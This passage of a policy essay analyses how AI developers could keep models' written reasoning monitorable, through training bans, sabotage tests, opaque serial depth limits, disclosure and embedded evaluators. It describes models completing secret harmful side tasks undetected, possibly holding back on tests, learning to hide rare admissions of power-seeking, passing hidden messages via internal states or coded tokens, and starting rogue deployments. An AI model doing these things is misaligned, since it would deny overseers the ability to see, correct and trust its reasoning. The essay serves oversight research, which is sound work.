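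Redwood Research describes two other incidents. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The incident with the earlier Claude Opus 4 seems to have happened because Anthropic was unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training at all. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that reasoning had also leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

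Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. If each sample had an 8% chance of showing the error, the chance of missing it in all 100 would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would usually miss an error that occurs at the 0.1% target rate. A reviewer would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so a developer that meets the target will need automated checks to prove it. Redwood guessed, with little inside knowledge, that Anthropic would have needed only a couple of person-weeks to build a fairly reliable process for catching such errors.

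#### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect training on the CoT and, when it checked past training, found that some of its AI graders had seen the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

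OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood saw a draft before publication and mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. His remaining concern was about rare statements. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then, the model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing its average monitorability score. He put the chance that the training had suppressed such evidence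 at perhaps 3%.

The small percentage is less reassuring than it looks because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood Research considers it plausible that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's reinforcement learning exceeds the total in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training damages monitorability. All but one of OpenAI's own experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, but they did not test whether models stop making rare admissions. Published research offers little help in setting a safe threshold, because *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings on whether reinforcement learning harms monitorability as inconsistent.

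#### What the accidents mean for a ban

Both companies would have broken an absolute ban, though neither seems to have been seeking an advantage. If rivals had treated each accident as defection, the agreement could have collapsed over errors whose effects nobody could measure. But if the rule excused all accidents, developers would have less reason to look for them. A workable ban would therefore require developers to scan their training automatically and report what they find. It would penalize only those that fail to scan or that repeat the mistake.

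Fixing the reward code may not undo the damage. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Anthropic says some of the oldest had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood makes a similar point about OpenAI, and warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this kind of training when other causes may matter more. A shared rule therefore shouldn't rely on a ban alone, but this is a weak reason to leave the ban out, since it would be easy to enforce.

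### Hubinger's proposal for a required level

A required level of monitorability would cover every cause of decline, including better pretraining. Developers already have some material for a common test. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data from OpenAI's monitorability tests and the code for calculating the g-mean² score. But a model trained on public test questions can get a misleadingly good score, so developers would also need to exclude those questions from their training data or keep some questions unpublished.

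Hubinger proposed a narrower test, in which labs would agree to use a model internally only if it still fails to complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use whatever interpretability techniques (methods for reading a model's internal activity) the lab uses in practice. He suggested starting with something weaker than a full ban, such as a joint statement by all the labs or a transparency commitment.

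The test would give the model an ordinary main task and a difficult, harmful side task to carry out secretly while an equally capable monitor watches. It would measure whether the model could deceive the monitor, regardless of what it would do by default. Testers would therefore have to get the model to try its hardest, which Hubinger called probably the trickiest part. They could train the model to complete the side task unnoticed, but he thought training directly against the monitor would eventually make the test too harsh. Ideally, testers would put about as much pressure on the model's reasoning as its real training did.

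Hubinger thought supporters and critics of CoT monitoring could both accept this rule. Some researchers believe that training on the reasoning could make it more informative, or that interpretability tools will make neuralese safe. If they are right, their models should pass. A lab whose model failed could improve its monitoring or reverse the change that weakened it.

Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, one of the test sets Hubinger had in mind, show how such a test might work. When the model reasoned at length, it completed the secret task unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Whoever writes a shared rule would have to decide whether 3.8% still counts as failing at sabotage. Anthropic had not trained the model on these tasks, so the company could not rule out that the model was holding back.

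Hubinger's rule also covers internal models, which a rule on releases would miss. In a post on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions two internal models, one of which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

One participant in the discussion questioned the premise, since models at both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently done serious things that monitoring failed to catch. A model that fails at sabotage in every monitored test can still do damage where nobody has switched the monitor on, as happened in the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach. The rule would need to require that the monitor used in testing also cover the model's real work.

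### Balesni's objections

Mikita Balesni, who wrote the 2025 position paper with Tomek Korbak, tentatively preferred Hubinger's proposal to no commitment. But he thought a rule against training neuralese models would work better while labs are competing so hard.

Balesni's first objection concerned incentives inside the company. By the time of the test, many people have worked hard on the model and have strong incentives to ship it. Staff would argue about whether the testers had pushed the model hard enough and whether the results applied to real use, and he expected these arguments to favour deployment. Reversing an architecture and repeating the training run would be extremely expensive, so he expected companies to settle for half-measures, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability.

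OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the fall in monitorability, as Balesni's argument would predict, but later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over observed misbehaviour. A company can evidently stop a model late in the process, but so far OpenAI has not done so because of weaker monitoring.

Balesni also objected that sabotage tests cover only a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for. A chain of thought can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, so a lab that judged monitorability by test scores alone would overestimate its safety. The possible loss of rare admissions at OpenAI is an example of what those scores can miss.

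Hubinger replied that opponents could more easily get a new neuralese technique removed from the next training run once they had clear evidence that it harmed monitoring. Without such evidence, they would be asking a company to give up a useful technique because of a prediction.

Balesni agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference at first but speed up later improvements in reasoning without text. Suppose a standard model and a looped model can both do four-minute problems without writing anything, and each generation improves the standard design by 50% and the looped design by 80%. After one generation, they can do problems of 6 and 7.2 minutes, a gap the developer could easily attribute to other changes. After four, they can do problems of about 20 and 42 minutes, but by then the developer has built its products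 and training methods around loops.

Their disagreement depends on whether small experiments can reveal this faster growth before a lab commits to an expensive run. OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT, which suggests that researchers can detect an immediate effect. Detecting a difference in growth would take several generations of test models. Until someone does that work, Balesni has the better case for settling the architecture early, but Hubinger's test is still needed for everything an architecture rule leaves out.

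Balesni proposed combining the two rules. The architecture limit would reduce the pressure on the tests, because staff would have fewer expensive designs to defend. He thought the limit would also make scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, less likely and give interpretability researchers more time.

### Disclosure and the burden of proof

Balesni was also interested in replacing the required score with a duty to disclose. Labs would report how monitorable their internally deployed models are, perhaps with an outside body confirming the methods and the unredacted results. He expected labs to game the results less, because a poor score would not block a model. Labs could also use experimental tests that are too unreliable to serve as a pass mark. In one test, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and see whether monitors detect it.

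OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to discuss monitorability in their system cards, which Korbak welcomed in a talk called *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends publishing monitorability evaluations. A duty to disclose would make the practice depend less on each company's goodwill. It could also build trust between labs, which would help if they are in an assurance game but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

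Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind make the general case for readable reasoning in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay that the DeepMind Institute published in 2026. They argue that the chain of thought lets people watch an AI's reasoning for scheming and deception, and that we must strive to keep it readable. Shah also advised on the 2025 position paper. Researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started the Institute as a forum for their ideas. Its essays do not represent Google's official view, so this one does not commit the company to any rule.

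Developers who share the aim still have to agree on who bears the burden of proof when one of them departs from readable reasoning, which matters most when the evidence for and against safety is close. An architecture ban puts the burden on the developer, which would have to persuade the other developers to grant an exception. Hubinger's rule also puts it on the developer, but only once the model exists. A duty to disclose leaves outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, using evidence collected by methods the developer chose.

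### One model under the four rules

Suppose a developer's current model has an opaque serial depth of 100 steps. Its successor runs the same layers twice, so its depth is 200. The developer did not reward the reasoning text of either model. In tests with 400 cases of misbehaviour and 400 innocent cases, a monitor catches 85% of the old model's misbehaviour and 80% of the new one's. It clears 95% of the innocent cases for both models, so the monitorability score, g-mean², falls from 0.81 to 0.76.

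An architecture rule that bans loops would stop the developer before training. A cap of 250 steps would allow this model, which has 200, but not another doubling to 400. If the developer had reached 200 steps by adding 100 new layers instead, the ban on loops would not apply, even though the model could do just as many steps without writing anything. The ban on rewarding the reasoning text would allow either version, regardless of the lower score.

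The model also appears to meet a required score of 0.75, but with 400 cases of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 either way, so the true score could plausibly be between 0.72 and 0.80. The model fails if the developer has to show that its true score is above 0.75, but passes if a critic has to show that it is below. The developer would need about 6,700 cases of each kind to reduce the margin to 0.01. Hubinger's test could give a different answer, because a monitor might miss more minor misbehaviour and still catch all the serious sabotage.

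Under a duty to disclose, the developer could use the model as soon as it had reported the new depth and scores. Rivals would learn that the depth had doubled and could ask whether it would double again. They might also increase the depth of their own models.

A combined rule could use the change in depth to decide how much proof the developer must provide. A model with the old depth would pass unless the tests showed it was below 0.75, while a deeper model would have to be above 0.75 even at the bottom of its margin of error. The looped model would have to wait for more tests or better monitoring. This would not remove the pressure to approve a finished model, but the developer would know before training that a deeper design would face a stricter test.

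### Whether interpretability could replace the text

All these rules would burden developers, and that burden may be unnecessary if researchers learn to read a model's internal activity directly. A developer could then let the model reason in whatever form worked best and inspect that activity instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the goal to a highly precise MRI scan of an AI model. He wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field had a real chance of success, but warned that AI itself was further ahead than interpretability and advancing very quickly.

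Hubinger's rule allows for this possibility because it does not require a lab to monitor through text. If interpretability tools let the monitor catch sabotage by a neuralese model, the rule permits the lab to use that model. A permanent ban on neuralese would forbid the model even then, which is the best argument for including a review date or an exception in any limit on architecture.

The objection is weaker as a reason to give up readable text now. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Mythos Preview that interpretability work on recent models gave it only limited reassurance. A model trained against a monitor of its internal activity could also learn to evade that monitor, so a ban on rewarding the reasoning text would have to cover internal activity as well. Anthropic already tries to avoid training against such monitors.

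Developers can also use interpretability tools on models that reason in text, so those that keep the text can check it against what the tools find. If the tools turn out to work on neuralese, developers that waited to adopt it will have lost some efficiency. A developer that switched first and then found that the tools did not work would have to replace its architecture at the stage when Balesni expects companies to be least willing to.

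## Checking that a developer keeps its word

Developers that agree to limit their architectures or to keep monitorability above a set level may still not trust one another to comply. A threat to retaliate deters cheating only if rivals find out soon enough, and even a lab that wants to cooperate needs some evidence that the others are doing so. The table lists five ways outsiders can get evidence, from the easiest to the most intrusive, with rough estimates of how long a breach could stay hidden.

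| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | How soon it would reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | A decline that the developer measured and reported | Anything the developer does not test or publish | At the next release or regular report |
| Tests through an interface | How a model behaves, and how much it can do without written reasoning | Architecture, training and models that outsiders cannot reach | Days or weeks after testers get the model |
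| Raw reasoning | Text that is becoming shorter, stranger or less informative | Reasoning that never reaches the text | Weeks, if access is continuous |
| Confirmed facts about architecture | How much a model could compute without text | Pressure on the text, and gains from better pretraining | Before training in principle, but six months or more with twice-yearly reports |
| Evaluators inside the company | Internal models, training code and unpublished results | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope | Days or weeks for the evaluators, longer for rivals |

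### Published scores

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has tried to work out what developers should publish. In a paper updated in November 2026, Davies and Bearman say CoT monitoring depends on five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, and that reasoning must be readable and reflect what the model actually computed. A monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and do so better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

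Davies and Bearman chose an indicator for each condition from a list of 21 candidates. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 on five questions: how informative it is, whether a good way to measure it exists, whether outsiders can verify it, how easily the developer can collect it, and how willing developers would be to disclose it. They then audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026.

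| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Score out of 25 | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture, to qualified outsiders | 22 for access, 17 for architecture | Partial at all three |
| Naturalness | How easily a person can follow the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | 18 | Partial at all three |
| Faithfulness | Results from three kinds of test | 19 or 20 for each kind | Partial at all three |
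| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | 19 | Partial at all three |
| Uplift | How much the reasoning improves the monitor's performance | 16 | Full at all three |

The list was chosen to cover every condition, so it does not simply contain the items with the highest totals. Uplift was included with 16 points, while reports of models evading monitors in real use were left out with 18. Optimisation pressure on the chain of thought (CoT) got the top mark for informativeness but the lowest for verifiability, and 12 points overall. A ban on rewarding the reasoning text is therefore hard for outsiders to check, though developers can check their own compliance fairly easily.

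Davies and Bearman acknowledge that the scoring has limits. The scale defines only 1 and 5, so the scores in between depend on judgement. Davies assigned the scores, and Oliver Guest, his co-author on an earlier version, reviewed them. About ten other researchers commented on the top-scoring indicators, but nobody scored the list independently. A difference of one or two points therefore means little.

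In Davies and Bearman's audit of three developers, uplift is the only indicator that any of them discloses in full, so the audit supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. They conclude that publishing the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator. The companies also use different tasks, conditions and measures for uplift, so a rival could not tell which of them benefits most from reading the reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest reporting every quarter or with each release. Quarterly reports would suit an agreement between rivals better because they could also cover models in internal use.

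### Tests through an interface

Outsiders rely less on a developer's figures if they can run their own tests. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, these groups apply their own methods, and for GPT-5 they examined scheming, deception and attempts to subvert oversight, among other risks.

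Rival labs can also test each other's models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 to check for safety problems. Anthropic argued that such tests work better when organisations compare notes, because no single team can think of every useful scenario. A competitor also has a strong motive to find faults, and some motive to exaggerate them.

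A tester can use an interface to make a model answer hard problems without writing out its reasoning, as AISI did with Astra. A large jump in score between versions suggests that more reasoning is happening outside the text. It does not show whether the developer added loops, improved pretraining or had the test questions in its training data.

The tester also has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer really uses. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI systems while they run, including CoT monitorability. The technology underlying 15 of them is already in commercial use. But these methods are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and an uncooperative company could lie about which model it is running.

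### Access to raw reasoning

Third-party access to raw reasoning scored highest of the 21 candidates because outsiders need it to check most of the others. An evaluator with the full text can repeat the developer's tests, reword the reasoning to see whether the model depends on its exact wording, and look for changes that nobody thought to measure.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a recent precedent. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR says the process gave it more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than earlier external evaluations. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, in which agents run without authorisation, but could not have made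 them very robust.

Four rivals accepted the same kind of scrutiny at about the same time, which is close to what a shared rule would require. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If rounds were nine months apart, though, a developer could make a change just after one round and hide it until the next.

Even with continuous access, outsiders can miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A looped model can write clear, honest text while doing more of its reasoning in the loops, and a reader would have to notice what the text leaves out. Outsiders can judge how much it could leave out only if they know something about the architecture.

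### Calculating opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turned one such fact into a number that a developer can calculate before training. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output.

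Different circuits can compute the same function, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of [max over paths *P* in *C* of Length(*P*)]

Here *f* is the function that the network computes. The circuits' size may grow at most polynomially with the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, an impossibly large lookup table could replace a deep network and make it look shallow.

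The definition then marks the points where people can read what the model passes on. In an ordinary reasoning model, these are the tokens. For each readable point *u*, *f*ᵤ is the function that computes it from earlier readable points, and the model's opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions:

Opaque serial depth = max over *u* of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit on its depth by measuring the longest path through a circuit they can construct. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the circuit can add them in pairs, so eight numbers become four, then two, then one.

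Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a function, which takes two steps. The second multiplies (one step), adds four numbers (two steps) and applies a function (one step), which takes four. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three, for a total of nine. If a designer ran the second layer five times in a row, it would take 20 steps instead of four, and the total would rise to 25 with no extra parameters.

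For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper limits by hand:

| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only about 2.6 times the depth. Even at the smallest model's maximum text length, only 120 of its 4,490 steps come from the length of the text.

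A hand calculation can take several hours for a new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds, although its results for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than those calculated by hand. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a test model that uses only part of its network, about 11 billion parameters, for each token. It gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses its whole network for each token. A developer can therefore make a model bigger without making it deeper.

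#### An ordinary model and a looped model

In November 2026 Redwood Research published its own version of the measure, with a simple estimate for standard transformers:

Depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in the hidden state, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. Suppose a model with 60 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 values processes a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 12 and 17, so each layer contributes 48 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps.

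| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, run once | 60 × 82 | 4,920 |
| 120 layers, run once | 120 × 82 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, run twice | 2 × 4,920 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, run four times | 4 × 4,920 | 19,680 |
| 60 layers with latent feedback over 1,000 tokens | 1,000 × 4,920 | 4,920,000 |

The measure counts two runs through 60 layers the same as one run through 120. Redwood Research found no open model with a written chain of thought that scored above 17,000. Four loops would put this fairly modest model above that level, and latent feedback would put it nearly 300 times higher.

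Redwood Research allows more powerful gates than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so figures from the two methods are not comparable. Redwood recommends that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both calculated the same way. Outsiders would learn more from this than from Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

Redwood Research also gives a stricter test, under which a model's tokens count as readable only if the model learned them from material people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not add outputs that lack a meaning people can understand, or modify the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not affect the result, so developers can determine a model's depth before training it.

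#### What depth misses

Because of the same feature, depth stays constant if the text turns into gibberish or the developer trains the model to make it look innocent. Depth also does not reflect gains from better pretraining. A low depth limits how long a hidden computation can be, but it is not evidence that the model writes down the rest honestly.

Agents could also exchange internal states instead of text messages, and overseers could then no longer read what the agents told one another. Depth would hardly change if each agent read the others' stored results from layers below the one it was computing, because those results would still move up the stack, as they do when a model looks back at its own earlier tokens. Redwood Research acknowledges this weakness in using depth as a measure and wants companies to describe how their agents communicate as well as how deep they are.

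The measure can also mislead in the other direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has a high depth for its number of layers because it includes long chains of calculations that each take very little compute. Redwood Research regards this as a flaw in the definition. Some models that draft a whole passage at once and then revise it count as shallow, although Redwood suspects that their drafts would be much harder to follow than ordinary reasoning. A cap on depth would therefore need someone with the authority to settle unusual cases.

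### Redwood Research's reporting proposal

A week after OpenAI released Astra, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies make three kinds of report. In the one on architecture, companies would publish the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their models, and an outside evaluator would confirm it. Ideally, they would also disclose whether their agents share internal states or memories. Companies could also, or instead, report how much a new technique improves reasoning without a chain of thought compared with how much it improves the model overall.

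Another report would cover monitorability, including stress tests of whether models can reason or communicate without showing it. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and perhaps also whenever a new technique greatly increases depth.

Companies would also publish a policy explaining how they identify risky architectures, what evidence would show that a design was safe to monitor, and how they weigh performance against monitorability. They would disclose roughly how much research computing power and how many researchers they devote to these designs. This could give rivals an early warning, because a company has to invest in a new architecture before it has a model to report.

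The reports would cover every general-purpose model, including internal research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Including prototypes would close the main gap in system cards. However, a company could still develop latent reasoning in small experimental models, which the reports would not cover, and report its depth only after scaling it up. The disclosures about research spending would partly make up for this.

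Redwood thinks an evaluator could confirm the depth figures without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims directly. This would protect trade secrets, but its reliability depends on how many employees know the truth. If each employee who knew about a false report had an independent 10% chance of revealing it, the chance of it coming out would be 88% if 20 employees knew and 27% if three did.

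Interviews are better suited to checking a frontier model's architecture than to finding a small change in the reward code, because many people help to design, train and run the model. But real employees do not act independently, and if the company punished the first person to speak, the others might keep quiet. A change made just after one report might also stay hidden for six months plus the time needed to prepare the next. That delay is within the ten-month limit for the more patient lab in the repeated game, but beyond the four-month limit for the less patient one.

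### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The evaluator could inspect training code, see models the company never releases and ask staff why they changed something. This could expose accidental or deliberate training on the reasoning text, which no test through an interface can reliably detect.

#### METR at Anthropic

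Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what its evaluators know. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic had also signed the White House accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

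Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how redaction works in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from speeding up rival developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions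 and whether the findings depended on the missing material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The access still revealed something outsiders could not have learned from Anthropic's public report. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version described a speed-up of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

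Requiring a minimum level of monitorability would raise the same problem. A developer could report that its model had passed even if its private analysis suggested that the true score was close to the minimum. Rivals would mainly need to know whether an evaluator who had seen that analysis agreed that the model had passed. Under its terms at Anthropic, METR could publish that kind of conclusion.

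#### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the research organisation Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The protocols also cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessments, including time to fix problems before publication.

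Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. This comes close to testing monitorability on real internal models, though none of the project's four questions is directly about architecture. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests.

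In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to say whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this.

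Apollo had secured the right to explain such limits in public. Without that explanation, readers can mistake a restricted assessment for a clean result. Another weakness of temporary pilots is that the developer knows when the assessors will leave. An agreement meant to deter secret changes would need evaluators who stay, or who can return at short notice.

Publication rules also affect how quickly rivals learn of a breach. If evaluators noticed a change within two weeks but had to give the developer three months to respond, rivals would hear about it after three and a half months. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives developers advance notice of security flaws that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. Unreadable reasoning will rarely have such a fix, so evaluators have less reason to delay announcing it.

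### Secrecy, copying and gaming

Developers have good reasons to protect their architectures. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share relevant details with evaluators but warns of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". A depth figure reveals less than a design does, but if a leading company reported a tenfold increase in depth, its rivals would learn that latent reasoning probably works at scale and might rush to copy it. The company could instead confirm that its depth was below an agreed multiple of an open model's, which would reveal less and would be enough to check a cap.

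Raw reasoning is sensitive because a rival could train its own model on it, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders, such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Google DeepMind has said it may share raw reasoning with outsiders when a particular assessment justifies it. Evaluators who work on the developer's premises do not need to take copies away, which addresses much of the concern about copying. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare the two, but it has to keep each company's secrets from the other.

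Any published measure gives developers a reason to improve the number instead of what it represents. Davies and Bearman try to limit this by specifying what developers should disclose but not which test they should use. They also expect several indicators to expose a developer that manipulates only one. But if each developer chooses its own tests, it can choose flattering ones, and nobody can compare the results. An evaluator could avoid both problems by running the same unpublished test at every company.

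Developers could game depth too. Redwood Research imagines a model in which one translator turns the internal state into a long block of text and another turns the text back into the internal state. The model would appear to communicate in words at every step, but the words could be a code for the numbers in its internal state, and the model could reason as freely as one with latent feedback. Redwood's test excludes this design because the developer has trained the tokens to represent a different kind of data. An evaluator who knew the architecture but not how the developer had trained the model might not notice that the words were a code.

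### Whether auditing is premature

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, doubts that the field is ready to audit claims about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could easily verify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She considers verification a valuable role for outsiders, but sees a greater need for far more evidence, both from the companies and from open-ended outside investigations.

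She wants investigators to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from one another's safety practices, which are legally and socially difficult for competitors to share in private. Scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions, and the public could judge whether the evaluators had done a good job.

METR's experience at Anthropic soon showed how hard this would be. Anthropic removed details partly because rivals might learn from them, which is one of the reasons Cotra wants companies to publish details. Sharing information with rivals and protecting it from them are easier to reconcile for safety methods than for evidence about what makes research faster, but a new architecture could affect both.

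Her objection is strongest against broad claims, such as that a model remains "sufficiently monitorable", because developers still disagree about which tests would establish that. It is weaker against precise claims, such as that a model's opaque serial depth is below twice that of a named open model, or that no reward code had access to the reasoning in a given training run. An evaluator with the right access could tell if either was false. Developers could start auditing these claims now, while researchers investigate what to measure when setting a required level of monitorability.

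## Standards bodies, industry pacts and competition law

Before an evaluator can check whether a model's opaque serial depth is below a limit, somebody has to set the limit and decide how to calculate depth. Redwood Research and Google DeepMind use different methods, and a standards body could choose one for everyone. It could also set a common test of monitorability, keep some of the questions secret and approve the evaluators who run it. If it certified the models that passed, rivals could rely on the result without seeing one another's designs.

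Even a fairly weak audit would help labs that almost trust each other. The lab in the assurance game needed to be at least two-thirds sure that its rival would comply. Suppose it is 60% sure, and an auditor then clears the rival. If the auditor clears every lab that complies and 30% of those that don't, the lab's confidence rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 83%. An auditor that caught only a quarter of breaches would still raise it to two thirds. If the lab started at 40%, the auditor would have to catch two thirds of breaches to raise its confidence that far.

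In the prisoner's dilemma, where *g* is 5, a certificate alone would not change a lab's incentives. A lab that abandons readable reasoning while its rival keeps it gets 4 instead of 2, so the standards body would need a penalty greater than 2, or greater than 4 if it caught only half of breaches. It could expel members, but that would hurt them only if customers, insurers or governments cared about membership. The body would also need a right to inspect, since a developer could otherwise submit its readable models and leave out an unreadable one that it uses internally. It could not inspect or penalise a developer that never joined.

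### The Frontier Model Forum's four norms

The industry already has a common text on the subject, though it falls well short of a standard. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work on the safety of advanced models. In its brief of 27 January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended four norms:

| Norm | What a developer should do | Room to depart from it |
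|---|---|---|
| Develop and publish monitorability evaluations | Run standard tests, once they exist, and report the results | Report "as appropriate" |
| Prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice" | Train the text only to produce better outputs and actions | "All else equal" and "where appropriate" |
| Prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work | Count the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning | "All else equal", and only until interpretability offers similar insight |
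| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature | Let the scores guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture | A developer "might" turn down a slight gain that made reasoning much less legible |

The norms on training and architecture apply only "all else equal". That condition may never be met, because a developer considers latent reasoning only if it expects to gain from it. In the game between labs, all else is equal only when *g* is zero, and a lab with nothing to gain would keep its reasoning readable without any norm. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

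OpenAI could have released GPT-6 Astra exactly as it did without breaching any of the four commitments. It published its monitorability results and discussed them in its release decision. If Astra does use recurrent depth, the lower cost per prompt would have been a reason to set aside the preference on architecture. Astra also still needs written reasoning for hard problems.

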